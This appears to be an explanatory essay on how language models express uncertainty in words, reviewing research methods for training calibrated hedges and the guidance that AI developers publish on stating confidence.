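Users learn little from a hedge that appears on nearly every answer. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and hedges 60% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. A hedged answer has a 40% chance of being right, and an unhedged one has a 90% chance. If the model instead hedges 90% of its wrong answers and 80% of its right ones, a hedged answer has a 78% chance of being right, and an unhedged one has an 89% chance. Users would lose little by ignoring the second model's hedges.

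It is less clear how quickly people stop noticing hedges, because each of these experiments lasted a single session, and Warren and colleagues showed each person only one answer. The Japanese results are the closest evidence, but they reflect a lifetime of hearing such phrases from other people. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. This suggests regular users might come to judge a system by its past accuracy and give its hedges less weight.

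Hedging can also make a system less popular. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Voters tended to favour longer answers and those with more confident statements, and to vote against answers that acknowledged uncertainty. These associations were weak and may partly reflect differences in the answers' content. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, so hedges worded differently might reduce a system's popularity less.

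Confident answers can also lower trust, but only when people discover a mistake. When Warren and colleagues revealed which answers were wrong, trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale, while learning that an answer was right raised it by only 0.5. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after a high-confidence indicator than after a low one. People who vote on answers without checking them don't discover the mistakes, so their votes can favour confident wording even when a hedge would have served them better. Developers who train models on listeners' reactions can avoid this problem by comparing each reaction with the correct answer.

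## Training models to choose the right words

A developer who wants a model to hedge well has to decide how confident it should sound about each answer and which words express that confidence. Researchers have based the level of confidence on the model's past accuracy, its judgment of its own answer, or agreement between repeated answers. Most then picked the words from a table, but two methods from 2024 trained the model on what a reader concluded from its text.

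### Early methods

BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook researchers built for small talk, sounded confident in about 29% of its answers to trivia questions, and only 14% of those answers were right. To fix this, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, separated predicting whether an answer was right from rewording it:

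1. They trained a small network, the *calibrator*, to predict from BlenderBot's internal activations how probable it was that an answer was right.
2. They *fine-tuned* BlenderBot, meaning they trained it further on new examples, to follow a marker for "don't know", low confidence or high confidence while keeping its original answer.
3. They requested high confidence when the calibrator's prediction was above 0.375, and low confidence otherwise.

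The calibrator's predictions were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.018. Human annotators found that 38.9% of the new system's confident answers were right, compared with 13.7% of BlenderBot's. However, the number of confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793, and the number that were both confident and right fell from about 145 to 28. The new system still got about 190 answers right in total. The researchers picked the cut-off that made confident answers most accurate, which favours a system that rarely gives confident answers.

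A calibrator that saw only the question did nearly as well as one that also saw the answer. It had probably learned which kinds of question BlenderBot often gets wrong, which is useful but doesn't show whether a particular answer happens to be right.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its own confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, without a separate calibrator. They set each target to GPT-3's accuracy on questions of the same type. If GPT-3 got 19% of a certain kind of subtraction right, they labeled every answer of that kind "19%". This can produce poor targets for individual questions. The researchers give the example of 10 × 10 = 100, which might get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

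In another version, GPT-3 chose one of five categories, each covering 20 percentage points. The researchers tried calling them "lowest" to "highest", but settled on "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" because those names worked very slightly better. A model can therefore learn to attach almost any label to a level of confidence. But readers would need a key to understand "Confidence: sam", so the experiment shows little about how well GPT-3 used English hedges.

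The table shows Brier scores on two kinds of arithmetic that were not in the training data. The "fixed percentage" is the percentage that scored best in training.

| Source of confidence | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Stated category | 0.290 | 0.127 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Fixed percentage | 0.341 | 0.153 |

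GPT-3's stated percentages did best on the questions with several right answers, although they were too low because those questions were much easier than the training questions. On multiplication and division, they did no better than the fixed percentage and worse than the categories, so neither format was clearly easier to learn.

Ordinary hedges proved harder to teach. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) taught GPT-3 to add a phrase depending on the probability of its top token. When the phrases were weakeners such as "I think", GPT-3 was right in 74% of answers with a weakener and 83% of answers without one. When they were strengtheners, it was right in 79% of answers with or without one, so readers could not use the phrases to judge which answers were more likely to be right.

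### Hedges chosen from a table

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, used a table of human readings to give the hedges meanings that people might recognize. They built the training data for Google's Gemini 1.0 models as follows:

1. The model answers each question four times.
2. For each answer, it judges whether the answer is true or false. The probability it gives "true", relative to "false", is its raw confidence.
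3. *Isotonic regression* corrects the raw confidence, using up to 2,000 questions with known answers. It finds the rising curve that best matches scores to how often the answers were right, so a higher score never becomes a lower one.
4. A table based on the University of Illinois survey converts the result to a phrase, such as "probably" for 63–74%.
5. The researchers add the phrase before, inside or after the answer and fine-tune the model on the result.

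The fine-tuned models' hedges were well calibrated on new questions from the same two trivia datasets. The training data included wrong answers as well as right ones, because removing the wrong ones made no significant difference. The researchers dropped a third dataset, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, because the models' confidence in their own answers was poorly calibrated on it, even after isotonic regression. A model that has learned a misconception will assign it a high probability of being true, and this method would then train the model to state it confidently.

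In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) aimed for faithfulness instead of calibration, so they did not need to know the correct answers. They had a model answer each of 5,654 questions ten times and measured its confidence in each answer by the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. They used a table informed by Vogel and colleagues' pooled data to convert that share to a hedge, and a second model worked the hedge into the answer. In a simpler version, a template added a sentence such as "It is likely." after the answer. They then fine-tuned the original model on all ten hedged answers to each question, so that it would learn to hedge without changing how often it gave each answer.

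Tao and colleagues also based their targets on how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning. They divided this agreement into five levels and had a stronger model, such as GPT-5, write the hedged answers for training.

Eikema and colleagues measured faithfulness with cMFG, which compares how decisive an answer sounds with how consistently the model gives it. These are the scores for three open models on PopQA, the set of questions about obscure people and works:

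| | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge inside the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge after the answer | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The gains are large, but a model that added "it's fifty-fifty" to every answer would score 0.75. The fine-tuned models varied their hedges. The 13B model used every available hedge, labeling 34% of its PopQA answers "impossible" and 2% "certain". Choosing hedges at random would score about 0.67, so a score of 0.78 suggests that the model learned something about its own consistency.

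Fine-tuning made the 13B model slightly less accurate on the three datasets that Eikema and colleagues tested. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points compared with the plain prompt. When the hedge was inside the sentence, it fell by three to seven points compared with asking the original model to hedge. Part of the second drop may be due to the scoring, which counted any response that contained a correct answer. A long, hedged response can mention several possible answers, so it is more likely to include a correct one.

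#### "It is impossible"

The fine-tuned model produced sentences such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us". During training, an answer was labeled "impossible" if all nine of the model's other answers to the same question contradicted it, and "almost impossible" if only one agreed. But an answer can be correct even if the model rarely gives it. On a hard question, the model might name ten different directors, one of them correct, and it would call all ten impossible.

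The word "impossible" comes from a table of the probabilities people infer from phrases, and it may indeed convey a probability near zero. But a person who is guessing would say "I'm guessing" or "I don't know". "Impossible" is also strongly negative, so readers take it as a claim about the director, when the only evidence is the model's own inconsistency. More than half of the model's PopQA answers included one of these two phrases.

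This may also explain why the two studies differ on where to put the hedge. Chaudhry and colleagues got the best calibration when the hedge came after the answer. They suggest that an earlier hedge affects which answer the model generates. Eikema and colleagues got better results with the hedge inside the sentence. Their other version put it in a separate sentence, so the model might write that somebody directed a film and then add "It is impossible." Of that version's 196 least faithful answers, 72% contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", compared with 48% of all its answers. The judge may have given more weight to the plain statement than to the sentence contradicting it.

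### Turning a confidence of 0.93 into a phrase

Suppose a model names the director of a film, and its answers at this level of confidence are right 93% of the time. Chaudhry and colleagues use a table that assigns both "almost certain" and "highly likely" to the range from 87% to 99%. To score the fine-tuned model, they converted each phrase back to the middle of its range, 93%, so by their measure either phrase conveys the model's confidence perfectly.

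People read the two phrases differently. The table below uses the means and standard deviations from Kucharski's quiz. The penalty is readers' average excess Brier score.

| Phrase | Mean reading | Standard deviation | Penalty without a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 94.0% | 5.8 points | 0.003 |
| Highly likely | 85.3% | 10.9 points | 0.018 |
| Very good chance | 79.2% | 9.9 points | 0.029 |

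The penalty to readers is about five times as large for "highly likely" as for "almost certain", although misreadings may account for some of the difference. Training a model on this table would not teach it to prefer either phrase. Splitting the range they share in the table would fix the problem, and so would choosing the phrase with the lowest penalty.

Eikema and colleagues' table assigns "certain" to every probability above 0.90. If readers take the word to mean 100%, the penalty is only 0.005, but seven in every hundred of the answers they consider certain, and so are least likely to check, will be wrong.

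If the model writes "almost certain (93%)", a reader who adopts the number has no excess penalty. Not everyone will adopt it, since 18% of best estimates in Wintle and colleagues' experiment fell outside the printed range. If 18% of readers went by the phrase alone, the average excess penalty would be 0.18 × 0.0035, or about 0.0006. For "highly likely (93%)", it would be 0.18 × 0.0178, or about 0.003, which is about the same as for "almost certain" without a number.

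The number is only as reliable as the model's calibration. If answers labeled "93%" were right only 70% of the time, the label would mislead more readers than a vague phrase would, and it would give them a more specific wrong estimate.

### Training on what a reader concludes

A table works for one phrase at a time, but a paragraph may contain several claims, some hedged and some not. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore judges the whole text by the forecasts readers make from it. It defines a model as linguistically calibrated if its text enables readers to make calibrated predictions about related questions.

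The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, Llama wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarized them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band as the answer and 5% named another, the summary would express about 90% confidence in the first band and 5% in the second. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write paragraphs with confidence statements.

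Reinforcement learning then improved those statements. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was

reward = log(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

Like the Brier score, this is a strictly proper scoring rule, so its expected value is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose the true chances of three diagnoses are 60%, 30% and 10%. A paragraph that leads the reader to those figures has an expected reward of

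0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.3 × log 0.3 + 0.1 × log 0.1 ≈ −0.90

If the paragraph states the first diagnosis so confidently that the reader assigns 95%, 3% and 2%, the expected reward falls to about −1.47. The model therefore benefits from mentioning plausible alternatives instead of only hedging on a single answer.

Collecting thousands of human forecasts would be too expensive, so Band and colleagues simulated a reader with two smaller models, trained to imitate how a large language model interprets a paragraph. One listed the answers that the paragraph supported, and the other gave each answer a probability. The reward included a penalty when these probabilities didn't add up to 1. Another penalty kept the model writing the paragraphs close to its earlier behaviour, to make it harder for that model to exploit mistakes in the simulated reader.

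With both human and simulated readers, the trained model gave better-calibrated forecasts than a version trained on the same questions for factual accuracy alone, and its accuracy was as good or better. Reinforcement learning also improved both calibration and accuracy beyond what training on the summaries had achieved, which is further evidence that the reward helped.

Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. That isolates the effect of the text, but people who use a chatbot bring their own beliefs and may average them with its answer. The model also often stated percentages, as in "I estimate with 75% confidence". The researchers describe reading a paragraph that lists answers with percentages as a simple extraction task. Their results with human readers are good evidence that the method works, but they don't show how much the words contributed,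 as opposed to the percentages.

#### Accepting or rejecting an answer

In *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), a speaker model produced several answers to the same trivia question, and a simulated listener accepted or rejected each one based on how confident it sounded, instead of giving a probability. Training favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected. This is a form of *preference optimization*, which trains a model to make the better of two answers more probable. Because the listener reads the whole answer, the speaker can also learn from implicit signs of confidence, such as tone or detail.

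The researchers trained three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a test, human listeners accepted 47% fewer wrong answers after the training and about as many right ones as before. The randomly placed hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment did worse, because they also made people reject some right answers. But the trained models declined to answer more often, so some of the improvement may come from wrong answers they no longer gave.

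A listener's yes-or-no reaction gives the speaker little reason to distinguish moderate from high confidence. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one count equally, the speaker does best when the listener accepts every answer that is more likely right than wrong. The speaker should then make an answer with a 60% chance of being right sound as acceptable as one with a 93% chance. Training with listeners who vary in caution would give the speaker a reason to distinguish the two, because a listener who accepts only answers above 80% should reject the first and accept the second.

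### Rewarding stated numbers

Reinforcement learning often gives a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. That encourages guessing, and a model loses nothing by being overconfident. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty in a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

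reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. It is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The reward rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer it considers most probable. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this. A model that honestly reported a 70% chance of being right would have an expected penalty of 0.21, but it could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. With the combined reward, the expected reward is 0.49 for the honest answer and 0 for the absurd one.

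In Damani and colleagues' tests, this reward improved calibration without making the models less accurate, while training on correctness alone made calibration worse. The method produces numbers, so expressing them in words takes another step. A program could take the model's 0.93, look up in a table how readers interpret each phrase, and choose the phrase with the lowest penalty, as in the example above. It could also print the number beside the phrase. Because the table is separate from the model, a developer could correct it or adapt it to one reader without retraining the model.

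Eikema and colleagues found some evidence that keeping the number separate loses little. They trained a version of the 13B model to predict its own consistency as a number, and it scored 0.81 on PopQA, compared with 0.78 for the hedges.

A developer who wants the model to write the words itself could put readers into the reward. If R is a reader's number for the hedge, the reward becomes y minus the average of (R − y)² over a panel of readers. Its expected value is

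p² − (m − p)² − variance

where m is the average reading. The model would lose reward both for choosing a word that means the wrong probability and for choosing one that readers disagree about. Like the original reward, this one depends on knowing the correct answers, and it would also need new readings whenever the model came up with new hedges.

### Methods that leave the model unchanged

Many developers can't retrain the model they use, so their easiest option is a better prompt. *MetaFaith*, by Liu and colleagues, uses prompts that ask the model to reflect on its confidence as it answers. It reports that these prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61% and that people preferred the resulting answers to the originals 83% of the time. Eikema and colleagues consider the typical gains slight and the resulting scores modest. Both descriptions can be true, because the 61% gain is the best case.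 These findings don't show how MetaFaith would compare with fine-tuning on the same model and questions.

Prompting can't correct a model whose sense of its own confidence is wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* adds an explicit correction and then has a language model rewrite the answer:

1. Estimate the confidence in an answer, for example from how many of 20 repeated answers have the same meaning.
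2. Correct the estimate with *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, w and b, to a set of answers known to be right or wrong.
3. Find the five hedges in a lexicon that best match the corrected confidence.
4. Give those hedges and the original answer to a language model, which rewrites the answer to sound as confident as the hedges.

Platt scaling works on the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of corrected confidence = w × (log-odds of original confidence) + b

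With w = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, a confidence of 0.90 becomes about 0.65. As long as w is positive, the correction does not change the order in which confidence ranks the answers.

That limits what the rewriting can achieve. Based on agreement between answers, it reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three datasets. Its effect on AUROC was smaller:

| Dataset | Original answers | Asked to hedge | Rewritten |
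|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Much of the improvement in calibration therefore came from making overconfident answers sound less sure in general. A user would still have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording closely followed the corrected confidence, with a correlation above 0.9, so a better confidence signal could improve the results. This version of the method is also slow because it needs 20 answers and a rewrite for every question, while Eikema and colleagues need repeated answers only to prepare the training data.

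### Problems that can remain after training

The methods differ in how much detail they can express and in who read the results.

| Method | Levels of confidence | Human part in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mielke and colleagues | 3, of which 2 used | Annotators rated tone and correctness |
| Lin and colleagues | Percentages or 5 categories | None |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 8 | Spot checks of the automatic steps |
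| Eikema and colleagues | 9 | Labels for 100 answers, based on a table |
| Band and colleagues | Open-ended | Readers made forecasts |
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Open-ended | Listeners accepted or rejected answers |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | Continuous, then 5 hedges per answer | Comparison with existing human ratings |

#### Simulated readers

A simulated reader, such as a judge model, may interpret hedges differently from people. Training makes this mismatch worse because the model adopts the simulated reader's meanings, and its reward can rise while people's errors grow. Of these studies, only Band et al. and Stengel-Eskin et al. measured the forecasts or decisions people made in response to the trained model's answers.

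*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* is the clearest example of the risk. It built its lexicon from three language models' ratings of sentences containing each hedge. It then used the same three models to judge whether the rewritten answers were calibrated, so the score would not reveal an error they shared. Large errors are less likely for common hedges, because the models had seen examples of human ratings and their average ratings correlated well with people's on a separate benchmark.

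The spread of the ratings is more doubtful. The paper uses it to measure how much readers disagree, but the ratings come from models. Each hedge in the lexicon has up to 180 ratings, from three models that rated 20 sentences three times each. These ratings may vary much less than the ratings of 180 people, or vary for other reasons.

Eikema and colleagues also helped their judge by including examples of how to score the hedges in its instructions. When they trained a model on a different list, with "maybe" for 40–55% and "definite" for anything above 90%, they changed the examples to match, and the score rose slightly, to 0.80. They conclude that the method is robust to the choice of hedges. This holds for a judge given examples that match the model's list, but an ordinary reader would have to guess which list the model uses.

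#### Fine gradations

A training table with wide ranges hides differences near the ends of the scale, as do the lexicons derived from readers' judgments. Chaudhry and colleagues use the same phrases for all probabilities from 0.87 to 0.99, so a reader would need a number to tell an answer with a 13% chance of error from one with a 1% chance.

Numbers don't guarantee fine gradations, either. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-3 only stated percentages that had appeared in its training data. Eikema and colleagues' numerical version had the highest cMFG of all their models, although it never predicted a confidence above 80% on PopQA. It was underconfident about the answers the model gave most consistently, but it avoided large errors by staying near the middle of the scale. A developer who compared only cMFG scores would choose this version and miss its underconfidence.

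#### New subjects

A model that has learned to identify hard trivia questions may not be able to identify hard legal ones. Most of these tests changed the subject only modestly. Lin and colleagues moved from one kind of arithmetic to another, and Eikema and colleagues moved from PopQA to two other sets of short factual questions, where the 13B model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Chaudhry and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of questions it was trained on.

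Band and colleagues went furthest, training on trivia and testing on science exam questions, biomedical questions and biographies of 500 people. Calibration improved on all three, although the readers in these tests were simulated. In the biographies, the model was also more accurate than the version trained for accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it tends to make less precise claims, which are easier to get right. In one biography, it used "certain" for the claim that an engineer had had "a profound impact" on Formula 1 cars, but gave two possible countries of birth. Scoring each claim separately doesn't show whether a model has become better informed or vaguer.

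LACIE's models, also trained on trivia, became much more truthful on TruthfulQA. This is encouraging because Chaudhry and colleagues' method, which relied on the model's judgment of its own answers, failed on those questions. The comparison isn't exact, since the models differed and a model can raise its truthfulness score by declining to answer.

The correction step in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* transferred less reliably. When the researchers fitted it on one dataset and applied it to another, it reduced the calibration error by 30% to 57%, again using agreement between answers. This range excludes one pairing because its published figures imply a higher starting error than any of the models had. The correction worked best when the models were overconfident to a similar degree on both datasets. It would make a model's hedges worse on a subject where the model is already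 well calibrated or underconfident, and a developer needs some questions with known answers to check for this.

### Developers' published rules

AI companies also tell their models in writing how to express uncertainty. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty, to acknowledge when it doesn't know something, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. These instructions combine calibration with faithfulness. A model can satisfy both with one word only if its internal confidence is well calibrated. The constitution doesn't specify what probability a word such as "likely" should convey.

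The first version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, was published in May 2024. It ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The Brier score produces the same order. If readers take a hedged answer to be 70% probable and stay at 50% when they get no answer, the penalties are 0, 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 1. The ranking alone isn't enough to decide when to hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before it.

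In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. It explained that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. With rules this general, the meaning of a model's hedges depends mostly on its training, and users can learn it only by checking how often answers with each hedge are right.
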